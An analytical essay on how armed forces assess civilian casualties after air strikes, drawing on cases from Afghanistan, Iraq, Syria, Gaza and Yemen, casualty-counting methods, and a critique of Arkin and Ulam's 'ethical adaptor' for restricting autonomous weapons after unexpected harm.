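Some civilian deaths go unrecorded even when the camera shows the bodies clearly. On 5 July 2008, American aircraft attacked a group of people walking through woods to a wedding in the Deh Bala district of Afghanistan. A military spokesman said that the strike had hit extremists and that the military did not believe it had harmed anyone else. According to Lewis and Vavrichek, the military had mistaken the group for fighters and acknowledged no civilian deaths until local people had found and identified the bodies. An American inquiry later confirmed dozens of civilian casualties.

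In such a case the error made before the strike carries over into the assessment. The crew had already identified these people as fighters, so it took every body on the screen for a dead fighter. Lewis and Vavrichek add that civilians could also be mistaken for fighters because they were near an enemy. In Uruzgan province in 2010, a drone crew wrongly judged two civilian vehicles to be carrying Taliban fighters, then judged a third to be hostile because it had joined them. A helicopter attacked all three and caused dozens of casualties.

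*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, 2013), a lessons paper Lewis wrote for the Joint Staff, also names misidentification as the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. It says that air strikes tended to cause more casualties per incident than other attacks, and that their results were harder to assess.

An autonomous weapon could easily reproduce the problem. Suppose its recognition software mistakes farmers carrying irrigation pipes for men carrying rockets. If the same software examines the scene afterwards, it will probably misidentify the pipes again and record a successful strike with no civilian harm. A second model with different training data might catch some of these errors, and so might a person who had not seen the first model's output. But both would have only the same few pixels to work from, without the personal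 knowledge that let the wedding party's neighbours identify the dead.

Longer surveillance does not guarantee a more accurate picture, either. Drones can watch a place for many hours, which is one reason officials have described them as precise. But in a 2014 paper, CNA reported that drone attacks in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than attacks by crewed aircraft. The two kinds of aircraft may have flown different missions, so the comparison does not show that drones caused the difference, but it does show that long surveillance did not by itself protect civilians. CNA's explanation is that planning and training matter as well as the aircraft.

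### What machine vision can recognise

Software has become good at finding damaged buildings in images taken from above, which is one part of assessing civilian harm. The usual method is to train a model on pairs of images that show the same place before and after the event, with the damage labelled by people. The best-known collection of these is xBD, which Ritwik Gupta and colleagues released in 2019. It covers about 850,000 buildings in areas struck by natural disasters and grades each as undamaged, slightly damaged, badly damaged or destroyed. The winning entry in the contest based on it scored roughly 0.8 out of 1 on a measure that combined finding the buildings and grading their damage. Models did best on intact and destroyed buildings and worst on the grades in between.

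Those grades matter if the bomb flattens the command post and blows in the windows of the apartment house. The software will easily detect the damage to the command post, but it may classify the apartment house as intact because the roof looks unchanged from directly above. Flying glass could still have injured everyone in the front rooms.

Ordinary satellite cameras can't see through cloud, smoke or darkness, but radar satellites can. In 2025, Hongruixuan Chen and colleagues therefore released BRIGHT, a dataset covering 14 events, including explosions and armed conflict. It pairs an optical image from before each event with a radar image from afterwards, at a resolution of a metre or better. The models they tested performed markedly worse on an event kept out of the training data than on events included in it. An armed force would often face the same problem, because the next war will involve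 different buildings and streets.

A simpler method shows the same unevenness in war zones. In 2024 Ollie Ballinger published a statistical test that looks for unusual changes in freely available radar images, and checked it against labelled buildings in Ukraine, Gaza, Syria and Iraq. Given one damaged and one undamaged building picked at random, the method rated the damaged one as more likely to be damaged 88 percent of the time in Ukraine and 81 percent in Gaza. These results are useful for mapping destruction across a city, but less useful for deciding whether one bomb damaged one neighbouring house, particularly in a street that has already been hit several times.

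Newer models will do better than these, and some probably already do. But the software detects changes in buildings, which don't show what happened to the people. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, an adult lying in the road covers about six pixels by two, and one lying under a roof doesn't appear at all. A perfect damage classifier would have labelled the school near Raqqa "destroyed", which the military already knew, and 40 people would still have been missing from the record.

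A designer could have the software estimate civilian casualties by measuring how much of a building had collapsed and multiplying that share by the number of people who usually live in a building of that kind. But the number of residents would come from the same sort of table as the pre-strike forecast, so a table that missed displaced families would make both figures too low by the same proportion. The two figures would agree, and a supervisor might take that as confirmation of the forecast.

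Other signals could help a little. If a weapon's operators noticed that twenty phones in the apartment house stopped transmitting when the bomb fell, they would have good reason to look more closely. But a phone may go silent because its owner died, the phone broke or a mast was damaged, and small children don't have phones. The Joint Staff's 2013 paper recommended looking into technologies for assessing civilian casualties after strikes.

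### Strikes that nobody assesses

The best argument for using software is that people often don't examine a strike's effects at all. Staff under pressure skip targets they consider minor, and armed forces have had this problem for decades. Software can examine every strike for which it has images, at any hour, and apply the same standard to all of them.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon reported to Congress that battle damage assessment had been slow and inadequate. *Battle Damage Assessment* (Diehl and Sloan, 2005), written by two members of a Pentagon team set up to improve the process, describes how officers looking for the next day's targets constantly competed for surveillance aircraft with officers checking that day's strikes. As guided weapons became more accurate, commanders increasingly accepted a predicted result instead of waiting for an assessment. That prediction may be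 quite reliable for the target itself, but for the target's surroundings it only repeats the collateral damage estimate made before the strike.

The team also watched analysts during a large exercise in South Korea in 2002. The analysts relied almost entirely on images, although the simulation could supply reports from more than 50 other sources.

Inspecting the site of a strike is sometimes too dangerous. In May 2009, US Marines called in air strikes during a battle in Farah province, Afghanistan. According to Lewis and Vavrichek, the Marines inspected the sites of strikes that had landed close to them, but not the compounds hit in the village, because of the risk to friendly forces. American commanders then publicly doubted reports of civilian deaths. An investigation later confirmed dozens of casualties from the strikes.

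In other cases, a recording of the strike may exist but nobody can find it. Officials in the campaign against Islamic State told McNerney and colleagues that people sometimes typed strike records into a log by hand and made mistakes. Some members of the team that assessed civilian casualties could not access the network that held the official assessments. After a change of software, one official had to fly to another country for a copy of a video database. Video and damage assessments were hardest to find for strikes in self-defence or in defence of partner forces. These strikes also had the least planning, because they are often urgent.

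The most serious recent allegation is that Israeli officers deliberately skipped damage assessments after some strikes in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine of Lavender, a decision-support system that marked suspected militants there. He based it on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One source said that officers assessed the damage only when the target was senior. For low-ranking targets, the source said, the air force reported whether the building had been destroyed, and the officers moved on to the next name without learning how many other people had died. According to this account, the emphasis was on producing as many targets as possible.

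The Israeli military rejected the investigation's main claims. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It also said that its procedures require it to assess the expected military advantage and collateral damage for each target individually, and it denied any policy of killing large numbers of people in their homes. These replies mostly concern checks before a strike, so they mostly don't address the claim about what happened afterwards. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't tell how many strikes went unassessed without the military's records. But the practice the sources describe is plausible, since it is a somewhat more extreme version of the habits Diehl and Sloan described twenty years earlier.

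If Abraham's account is right, software could have prevented part of the failure. Machines could easily have checked images of every bombed building in Gaza and produced a complete list of damaged homes, though not a list of the dead. The officers in the account already knew whether the building had been destroyed. They had no information about who had been inside, and a damage classifier would not have provided it.

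As a rough illustration, suppose 100 strikes harm civilians and a human staff reviews the video of half of them, with the 10 percent detection rate from the Afghan study. The staff would detect the harm in five cases. A machine with the same detection rate that reviewed all 100 would detect it in ten, but the other 90 would have assessments that show no civilian harm. With the human staff, 50 strikes would have had no assessment, so an investigator would at least know that nobody had reviewed them.

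The machine would be more useful if it recorded people visibly hurt in the open and marked every strike that damaged a building where people might have been as unresolved until evidence arrived from another source. In a city, most strikes would fall into this category, and the list could run to thousands of addresses. Someone would then have to call the hospitals, talk to the neighbours or send a team. Lewis told PBS NewsHour that the US military objected to site visits in Iraq and Syria because it had no resources for them and they put its own troops at risk. He suggested working more closely with the journalists and aid organisations who were already visiting the sites.

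## Turning observations and reports into a casualty figure

After a strike, an armed force may have some video, a hospital's admissions list, a few social media posts and a neighbour's account. To count civilian casualties from these, an assessor has to judge how many people were killed or injured, how many of them were civilians, and whether the strike was the cause. A mistake about any one of these can by itself reduce the count to zero. In the campaigns with the best public records, all of them American-led, people made these judgements, though software could take over parts of the work.

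Casualties are hard to count even when everyone agrees that a strike hurt civilians. In June 2016 a strike on an Islamic State fighter near Mosul University killed five civilians and wounded four. The military recorded two injured civilians, both visible on video before the strike. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) reports that the dead included a man in a courtyard full of trees and another under the tarpaulin of a fruit stall, both hidden from an overhead camera.

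Attackers know where they aimed, which should make it easier to decide which strike caused the harm, but their records can be wrong. The US-led coalition against Islamic State compared each allegation with its strike log, and an Air Force captain said it had "100 percent accountability" of where its weapons landed. *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) found that the log put the nearest strike 600 metres from a water plant in the town of Qaiyara, although the coalition had itself published a video of a direct hit on the plant. A weapon that automatically recorded the time and coordinates of every release would probably do better. It could still get the cause wrong if several air forces were bombing the same town, or if a secondary explosion killed people streets away from the aim point.

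### Who counts as a civilian

Suppose video of a road after a strike shows the bodies of six men, two women and two children. No weapons are visible, and nobody has identified the dead.

| Rule for the dead of unknown status | Civilian deaths recorded |
|---|---|
| Presume that everyone is a civilian | 10 |
| Presume that adult men are combatants | 4 |
| Leave the men's status open | 4 to 10 |

The count changes from row to row although the video is the same. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and since 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has included a similar presumption. But these rules govern whom a force may attack, and a force could follow them and still classify the dead differently. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) excludes civilians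 who lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. That exclusion is reasonable, but somebody has to decide who took part, often using the intelligence that led to the strike.

In 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in The New York Times that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence cleared them after their deaths. In 2016 the Director of National Intelligence denied that officials treated every military-age man near a target as a combatant. He estimated that 473 strikes outside the main war zones had killed 64 to 116 non-combatants, while outside groups' estimates ran from about 200 to 900. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that gap came from differences in who was counted as a combatant.

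Most of the gap between the military's and Khan's counts of civilian deaths at Tokhar, in Syria, came from disagreement about who the dead were rather than how many there were. A special operations task force reported in July 2016 that it had killed 85 fighters there, and its investigation later found that seven to 24 civilians might have died among them. Khan visited the hamlet, documented the names of the dead and concluded that more than 120 villagers had died. Survivors told her there was no sign that Islamic State had been near the houses.

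CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's count for 2025 left out everyone who died in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The Intercept puts the campaign's death toll at more than 220 by July 2026 and regards the targets as civilians, whereas the administration calls them "narco-terrorists", according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Better cameras would not settle whether the dead were civilians. The designers of an assessment system would have to choose a rule for counting people whose status is in doubt, and that choice could change the count more than any improvement in the sensors.

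### How little "no harm seen" proves

Suppose that 10 percent of strikes harm civilians, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm but detects only 10 percent of the harmful strikes, about the rate that the study of air video in Afghanistan found. Out of 1,000 strikes, 100 harm civilians. The assessment detects the harm in ten of them and misses it in 90. The other 900 strikes also get a clear result, so 90 of the 990 clear results are wrong. A clear result therefore lowers the chance that a given strike harmed civilians only from 10 percent to 9.1 percent.

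If *p* is the share of strikes that harm civilians and *d* is the detection rate, the formula is:

Chance of harm after a clear assessment = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

| Detection rate | Clear assessments per 1,000 strikes | Harmful strikes among them | Chance of harm after a clear assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 90 | 9.1% |
| 50% | 950 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |

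These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has reliable values of *p* and *d* for most campaigns. If 20 percent of strikes harmed civilians and assessments detected 10 percent of those cases, a strike with a clear result would still have about an 18 percent chance of having harmed civilians. False alarms would make a clear result slightly less reassuring, because fewer harmless strikes would receive one.

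Looking again helps only if the second look could reveal something the first could not. Ten clear results from independent sources, each with a 10 percent chance of detecting harm, would lower the probability of harm from 10 percent to 3.7 percent. Ten passes of the same camera over the same roof provide little more evidence than one. A system that treated each pass as independent evidence would soon calculate a misleadingly low probability that anyone was hurt.

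### A field survey near Mosul

Finding out how often strikes kill civilians requires examining every strike in an area, including those nobody complained about. Khan and Gopal did this in three areas of northern Iraq after Iraqi forces retook them: the centre of the small town of Shura, downtown Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded district of eastern Mosul. They visited the sites of all 103 air strikes from the period of Islamic State rule. They used satellite images to avoid missing any, and left out damage from ground combat and demolitions. They interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and checked each alleged death with local administrators, health officials or security forces.

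Khan told PBS News Hour that 20 of the 103 strikes had caused civilian casualties, and that about half of those had no discernible Islamic State target nearby. The rate varied a lot between places. Qaiyara's 40 sites accounted for 13 of these 20 strikes, and the other 63 sites accounted for seven. Most people had left Shura before most of the bombing.

The Iraqi air force had carried out some of these strikes, so coalition analysts compared the sites with their own log. They classified 30 as probable coalition strikes because the log had a strike within 50 metres. Six of the 30 had killed at least 21 civilians. When Khan and Gopal widened the distance to 600 metres, they had 65 strikes, of which 15 had killed at least 54 civilians. At either distance, about one strike in five had killed civilians. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq,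 or one in 157, so the survey's rate was 31 times as high.

The figure of 31 probably overstates the difference for the whole campaign, because the survey covered three built-up areas, while the 14,000 strikes presumably included many on targets far from any houses. The rate of six in 30 also comes from a small sample, so the true rate for strikes like these could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 39 percent. But even 8 percent would be about twelve times the official rate. In Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), Khan said that the coalition had not acknowledged any of the 21 deaths from the strikes that best matched its own log, a simpler result that needs no extrapolation.

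Other limits make the survey's count more likely to be too low. The survey left out western Mosul, where the fighting may have killed the most civilians, and all strikes after December 2016, when more commanders on the ground gained the power to call them in. The families of Islamic State members had fled or were in camps, so nobody could report their dead children. Gopal also thought the coalition had better informants in this area than elsewhere. The count could also be too high, because some relatives may have had reason to hide a dead man's links to Islamic State, and the search for signs of fighters could only partly correct for that.

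The coalition had not replied publicly three weeks after publication, although Khan and Gopal had sent it names, photographs and witnesses' contact details more than a month before. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian told them at the coalition's air operations centre that finding the truth had "got to be a combination of both" the view from the air and interviews on the ground.

Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, the coalition's former commander, gave the fullest defence of its method shortly before the survey, in *Response to Samuel Oakford on ForeignPolicy.com*. He wrote that the coalition assessed every allegation and that its critics often relied on scant information from questionable sources. The coalition had classed 258 of 270 allegations from Airwars as non-credible. It had found no strike of its own near 119 of the 258, and 60 were too vague to assess. The other 79 lacked sufficient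 evidence or were still under assessment. In more than half of the 258 cases, therefore, the coalition did not know whether it had hurt anyone.

Townsend also reported credible civilian casualties in only 0.32 percent of "engagements". The average strike included about two engagements, so the rate per strike would be up to twice as high. Anyone comparing the records of two forces or two machines would have to check that both use the same unit.

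Stephen Renner, who teaches strategy at the Air War College, gave his personal view in *Response to The New York Times' "Civilian Casualty Files"*. He objected that 103 sites were few compared with the more than 118,000 munitions that coalition aircraft had delivered by the end of 2019. The main problem is how the sites were chosen. A random sample of 103 strikes from the whole campaign would give a fairly good estimate, but Khan and Gopal picked three places, which may not have been typical.

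### The Pentagon's own assessments

Through information requests and lawsuits, The New York Times later obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments, dating from 2014 to early 2018, of alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. Assessors had judged 216 of the 1,311 allegations credible. Khan found one case in which they had visited the site and two in which they had interviewed witnesses or survivors.

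Most of the rejected allegations never reached video review. Assessors dismissed more than half because they found no matching strike in the log, or found too many possible matches. They closed about a quarter because the report lacked details such as a specific location. One rejected allegation concerned a strike on a funeral in Mosul that killed 11 people. An officer searched the log for strikes near the closest cemetery, found none and closed the case. The mourners had gathered at the dead man's home, as is usual there. Software could search the log faster, but it would make the same mistake if it searched only near cemeteries.

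When assessors did review video, they often had very little. After strikes in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul in January 2017, they watched 82 seconds of footage, saw no dead or injured civilians and rejected the allegation. In September 2020, after years of inquiries from the newspaper, the Pentagon acknowledged that sixteen civilians had died.

Outside evidence seems to have made the official counts more accurate. Journalists or other organisations had already investigated about 37 percent of the credible cases on the ground, and in those the official death toll roughly matched theirs. In the other credible cases it checked, Khan's team found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had acknowledged. The official files mentioned dead or injured children in 27 percent of cases, but the team found that children had been killed or injured at 62 percent of the sites it visited.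 Those sites were not a random sample, because the team had to locate each one exactly and find survivors. Captain Bill Urban, a Central Command spokesman, replied that investigators may be unable to reach sites in hostile territory, and that the military does its best in the circumstances.

A correct assessment can also fail to reach the public count. In September 2015 the coalition bombed the Mosul homes of Basim Razzo and his brother, killing four members of the family. Within six weeks, its assessors had concluded that civilians had probably died. But the coalition left the deaths out of its public count for more than a year, which a spokesman attributed to "an administrative oversight".

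### How outside reports fit together

Hospital lists give names, injuries and dates, but they miss people who died at the scene and rarely show which strike was responsible. Local media and social media report quickly and often identify the street, though many posts repeat a single original report. Neighbours know who was at home but may be wrong about the time or the aircraft. Casualty recorders such as Airwars collect all of this and grade each allegation. The coalition sometimes asked Airwars for the coordinates of a building or the number of dead.

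Software could do a lot of this work well. It could match different spellings of a name, work out where someone filmed a video, and recognise that fifty posts come from the same clip, which it should count as one source.

If two lists of the dead overlap, statisticians can estimate how many people are missing from both. Suppose a hospital lists 60 of the dead, a neighbourhood committee lists 50, and 30 names are on both. The committee has found half of the hospital's names, so it may have found about half of all the dead, which gives a total of 100:

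Estimated total = (names on list A × names on list B) ÷ names on both lists

The lists contain 80 different names, so about 20 people are on neither. This method works only if the matching is accurate and being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. If both lists tend to miss families who died together with nobody left to report them, the estimate will be too low.

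In a 2025 Lancet paper, Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues applied a three-list version of this method to Gaza, using hospital records, an online survey and social media obituaries. They estimated about 64,000 deaths from traumatic injury by the end of June 2024, when the health ministry had counted about 38,000. Their figure does not separate civilians from combatants or link deaths to particular strikes. The method is useful for a city or a month of bombing, but a single strike usually produces too few names for it to work.

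### Why the totals differ

Organisations that count casualties also differ in how much evidence they require:

| Who counts | Main evidence | What it takes to count a death |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense | Strike logs, video, intelligence, outside reports | It is more likely than not that a US operation caused it |
| Airwars | Local media, social media, other groups' reports, military statements | A graded allegation, with low and high totals |
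| Former UN mission in Afghanistan | Interviews, site visits, medical and official sources | At least three independent types of source |
| Khan and Gopal | Site visits and witnesses | Confirmation from a local official |

The American standard is fairly easy to meet on paper. According to the Department of Defense, it is met when there is reason to believe that a US operation hurt civilians and no greater reason to believe that it didn't. Yet the American totals are much lower than Airwars's. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) compares a Pentagon count of 22 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria in 2019 with an Airwars estimate of 465 to 1,113. Responsible Statecraft (2022) reports that the coalition acknowledged 1,437 deaths over the whole war against Islamic State, while Airwars estimated 8,192 to 13,243.

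The Pentagon attributes such differences to methods and sources. It has plans and intelligence that outsiders lack, and it considers media reports and interviews valuable but sometimes incomplete or wrong. That is true, but assessors have not always followed the written standard. In the battle for Raqqa, according to Doug Irving, officials wanted a "smoking gun" before they would investigate a report. Human Rights Watch's *US-led Coalition in Iraq's Lame Boast on Civilian Death Inquiries* (2017) reports that after the coalition found insufficient evidence of harm from a strike in Mosul in April 2017, a researcher offered it the names of 13 dead civilians and the contact details of a witness who knew them. A spokesperson did not take up the offer and replied that the coalition had considered all reasonably available evidence.

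The gap between official and independent counts is sometimes narrower. *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (Finley, 2026) reports that a Pentagon review attributed 153 civilian deaths to three strikes in April 2025. Airwars had recorded reports of at least 224 civilian deaths for the whole campaign. Most of the gap can close when assessors accept that a few very deadly strikes harmed civilians.

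### Staged, hidden and inflated harm

Both sides in a war have reasons to mislead whoever is counting the casualties. Crisis Group notes that Islamic State put civilians in danger and then exaggerated the harm to cause outrage. A group can also pass off dead fighters as civilians, or film an old injury and present it as new. Attackers can hide harm too. An analyst who captured strike imagery told Khan that superior officers would often "tell the cameras to look somewhere else" when they knew they had hit a bad target.

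Both the number of deaths and their cause can be in doubt. After an explosion at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City in October 2023, the health ministry blamed an Israeli air strike and reported 471 deaths. American intelligence agencies estimated 100 to 300, and Human Rights Watch concluded that the evidence pointed to a misfired rocket of a type that Palestinian armed groups use. A system that relied on the first reports would have recorded too many deaths and probably the wrong attacker.

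But ignoring the enemy's reports would also have produced serious errors. Islamic State's media agency released an accurate propaganda video of rescuers carrying limp bodies out of the ruins in Zerai. Houthi television broadcast pictures of corpses after the American strike on the port of Ras Isa in April 2025, and the Pentagon later accepted, in its review, that 80 civilians had died there.

Deception can make reports much weaker evidence of harm. Suppose again that 10 percent of strikes harm civilians, and that local people report harm after 60 percent of the harmful strikes and, by mistake, after 5 percent of the harmless ones. A report then raises the chance of harm from 10 to 57 percent. Now suppose that the enemy learns how the system works and fabricates reports, so that half of the harmless strikes produce one. True reports still arrive, but the system can no longer tell them from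 false ones, so a report raises the chance of harm only from 10 to about 12 percent.

Assessors can guard against false reports by looking for evidence that is hard to fake, such as names that match identity records, hospital admissions from the right hour, or remains at the site. American assessment cells are supposed to check reports for disinformation, and an automated system would need to do the same. If it restricted a weapon whenever reports of harm came in, the enemy could easily disable the weapon by inventing casualties. But requiring confirmation from the system's own cameras would still leave the family in Zerai out of the count.

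### What the assessment should contain

A single number hides most of what a supervisor needs to know. Suppose the air force bombs the command post beside the apartment house at night. A useful record the next morning might contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| People hurt | Two bodies in the street; unknown in the apartment house, where 12 to 24 people may have been in the damaged half |
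| Civilian status | Unknown for the two in the street; residents presumed civilian |
| Cause | Probably this strike; no other recorded nearby that night |
| Sources | Twenty minutes of drone video and one neighbour's post; nobody has contacted the hospital |
| Civilian casualties | 0 to 26, unresolved |

The range is wide because there is little evidence, and a call to the hospital could narrow it within minutes. A system that had to give one number would probably enter zero, since it had not confirmed any civilian casualties. The record also needs a date because counts change. Zahn and two co-authors (2026) note in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the Pentagon's latest annual report newly acknowledged nine deaths in addition to the 153.

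Campaign totals should also include unresolved cases. By February 2025, the Department of Defense had confirmed no civilian casualties in Yemen for 2024, but said it was still assessing eight reports from outside organisations. A database that recorded only the zero would omit those eight reports.

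## A design that restricts a weapon after unexpected harm: Arkin and Ulam's ethical adaptor

A casualty estimate, even a rough one, is useful only if it changes what the weapon does next. The most explicit published design for this is the "ethical adaptor," which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and a graduate student, Patrick Ulam, built at Georgia Tech in 2009. The software compares the harm a robot was predicted to cause with the harm it observed afterwards. If the harm was worse than predicted, the robot loses some of its weapons, and eventually all of them. The prototype controlled only a simulated autonomous aircraft.

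The US Army Research Office funded the work. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the grant was $300,000 over three years, far less than Arkin had received for any earlier Pentagon project. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), described the aim as an artificial "conscience" that would keep a robot within the law of war and its rules of engagement. The project also surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public. Just under half of the respondents thought guilt would be a useful emotion for a military robot, and three quarters were against anger.

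### Arkin's case for armed robots

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin hypothesizes that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than human soldiers do. He argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge. It could also combine information from more sensors and reports than a person can, and it need not share the human habit of fitting new information to an existing belief. Arkin expects this "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations in wars between states. He also supported a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet international standards.

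The argument is most persuasive for killings that soldiers commit out of fear or rage. It is less persuasive for air strikes, because drone crews already sit far from danger, and the crew in Uruzgan still misjudged three civilian vehicles. A machine without emotions could make the same mistake when analysing the same video, unless it detected that its assessment was uncertain and held back.

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner assume that a robot can accurately tell enemies from civilians and estimate its own certainty, though they admit that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects, asking how anyone could ensure that a robot classifies people correctly in wars where fighters wear no uniforms. Misclassifying people would distort both the forecast of harm and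 the later count that the adaptor uses.

### The forecast before firing

The forecast comes from another part of the same system, the ethical governor. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that researchers generally credit it as the first working example of a machine that reasons explicitly about ethics. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons themselves, and makes four checks:

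1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty?
2. Would the attack break any prohibition, such as the ban on attacking cultural property? A single violation blocks it.
3. Do the rules of engagement oblige the robot to fire? Mere permission is not enough.
4. Which combination of weapon, firing pattern and release position is most likely to destroy the target with the least collateral damage? If even the best option would do too much harm for a target of that importance, the robot holds its fire.

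In an early interview, Arkin told Ubois that the starting point was a robot that was never allowed to fire on its own, with exceptions added only for situations it could clearly recognise.

One simulated case resembles a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The robot finds enemy soldiers in a cemetery inside its kill zone, the area where it may attack. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery is classed as cultural property. This is a fairly easy case for a machine, because the protected place is on a map and the robot doesn't have to count people.

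The fourth check is much harder because it requires an estimate of collateral damage. It also depends on the target's importance to the mission, or "military necessity", and a person assigns that rating. In the prototype, the most important targets could justify even a high level of collateral damage.

### How the guilt variable works

After each attack, the robot assesses the battle damage using its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. If the observed harm of any type exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, the adaptor increases a number called guilt. The margin can be zero, in which case a single unexpected death increases the number. Criticism from operators can also increase it. Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot feels nothing and that "guilt" is only the name of a variable.

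They adapted the formula from a psychological model of when people feel guilty:

guilt = a(β − θ)

β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄ + τ

Here β is the seriousness of the incident. It is the sum of four kinds of harm (β₁ to β₄), each multiplied by a weight (σ₁ to σ₄), plus an amount that depends on the operator's input.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the authors' example |
|---|---|---|
| β₁ | Friendly casualties | 0, with infinite weight |
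| β₂ | Civilian casualties | 2, with a weight of 1 |
| β₃ | Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 1, with a weight of 50 |
| β₄ | Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allows | 1, with a weight of 25 |
| τ | Amount added from the operator's input | Left out, so in effect 0 |
| θ | The robot's guilt threshold, set before the mission | Left out, so in effect 0 |
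| a | Scaling factor from 0 to 1, lower for more important missions | 0.75, for medium importance |

The adaptor adds the guilt from each attack to the running total, which can only rise during a mission. The robot's weapons are grouped by destructive power, and each group has its own guilt limit. The most destructive group has the lowest limit, so the robot loses those weapons first. When the total reaches the maximum, the robot loses all its weapons. It can stay in the field as a scout, but it may not fire again until people have reviewed what happened or an operator overrides the ban.

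### The authors' example

A robot helicopter patrols between two kill zones with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. In the first zone it finds an enemy unit, forecasts no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings, and drops a bomb. Ground forces nearby then discover that the bomb has killed two civilians. The robot itself sees that it has badly damaged a civilian building. The adaptor calculates:

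guilt = 0.75 × (2×1 + 1×50 + 1×25) = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

The total of 57.75 is below the maximum of 100, so the robot may continue. But the total is above the limit for bombs, so the robot can no longer use them. In the second zone, it attacks with Hellfire missiles and again causes more civilian casualties than it forecast. The total reaches the maximum, and the adaptor switches off every weapon.

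Arkin and colleagues call the weights arbitrary and warn against using any of the numbers in a real mission. Their example illustrates the mechanism without establishing how much restraint is right. But anyone building a real system would have to choose such numbers, and small choices can greatly affect the result. For example, they count the two deaths as 2 under β₂ but only as 1 under β₃, because they treat the error as an underestimate by one level, from no harm to low harm. Yet they define β₃ as a number of casualties. If both deaths counted under β₃, guilt would be 0.75 × (2 + 100 + 25) = 95.25, and the robot would be close to a total ban after one bomb.

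The weights also make a friendly casualty count far more than a civilian death within the allowed number. A single friendly casualty disarms the robot at once. Each such civilian death adds at most 0.75 to the total on this mission, so it would take 134 of them to push the total past 100.

### When nobody reports the deaths

In the example, the robot learned of the two deaths only from the ground forces' report. Without that report, it would have counted only the damaged building, and guilt would have been 0.75 × 25 = 18.75. The table compares the original example with several variations. The last column shows how many attacks it would take to push the total above 100 if every attack had the same result.

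| Situation | Calculation | Guilt | Attacks until a total ban | Civilians killed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' case | 0.75 × 77 | 57.75 | 2 | 4 |
| Nobody reports the deaths | 0.75 × 25 | 18.75 | 6 | 12 |
| High-importance mission | 0.5 × 77 | 38.5 | 3 | 6 |
| High-importance mission, nobody reports the deaths | 0.5 × 25 | 12.5 | 9 | 18 |
| Forecast and allowed harm | 0.75 × 2, at most | 1.5 | 67 | 134 |

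In practice the robot would lose its bombs along the way, so the results would probably change. But the table shows how strongly the adaptor's restrictions depend on the information it receives. The robot in the second row has killed as many people per attack as the one in the first row but keeps its weapons three times as long.

The second row may be optimistic, because it assumes the robot notices the damage to the building. Suppose instead that each attack kills two people indoors and leaves the building looking intact. If someone detects the victims, the attack adds 0.75 × 52 = 39, so three detections bring a total ban. At the 10 percent detection rate from the study of air video in Afghanistan, three detections would take 30 attacks on average, which would kill 60 people.

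Information can also arrive too late. By the time the girl across the alley from the weapons workshop died in hospital, the robot's mission would probably be over, so her death could affect only the review afterwards.

### What the score measures

The last row of the table describes a robot that forecast both the deaths and the damage to the building, for a target important enough to allow them. The deaths are the same as in the paper's example, but guilt rises by 1.5 at most. If the adaptor strictly follows the comparison with the forecast, guilt doesn't rise at all, because the harm didn't exceed the forecast.

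This is defensible because the adaptor exists to catch bad forecasts, and this one was correct. Somebody had also decided in advance that the target was worth the harm. But a supervisor who sees a low guilt score can conclude only that the robot caused little unexpected harm, since it may still have killed many civilians whose deaths were forecast.

High forecasts also help anyone who wants the robot to keep its weapons. Raising the forecast makes the governor block more attacks on unimportant targets, but few or no additional attacks on the most important ones, because it allows a lot of collateral damage there.

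The discount for important missions is harder to defend. Importance already affects how much harm the governor allows before an attack, and β₃ and β₄ count only the harm above that level. The factor *a* then reduces the score again. Arkin and colleagues explain that significant collateral damage is acceptable in high-priority missions without much guilt. But if the forecast missed two people in a house, it was equally wrong whether the target was a general or a truck. Losing weapons does matter more in an important mission, and a commander could reasonably want to delay it. Raising the limits at which the robot loses its weapons would do this openly and keep scores comparable between missions.

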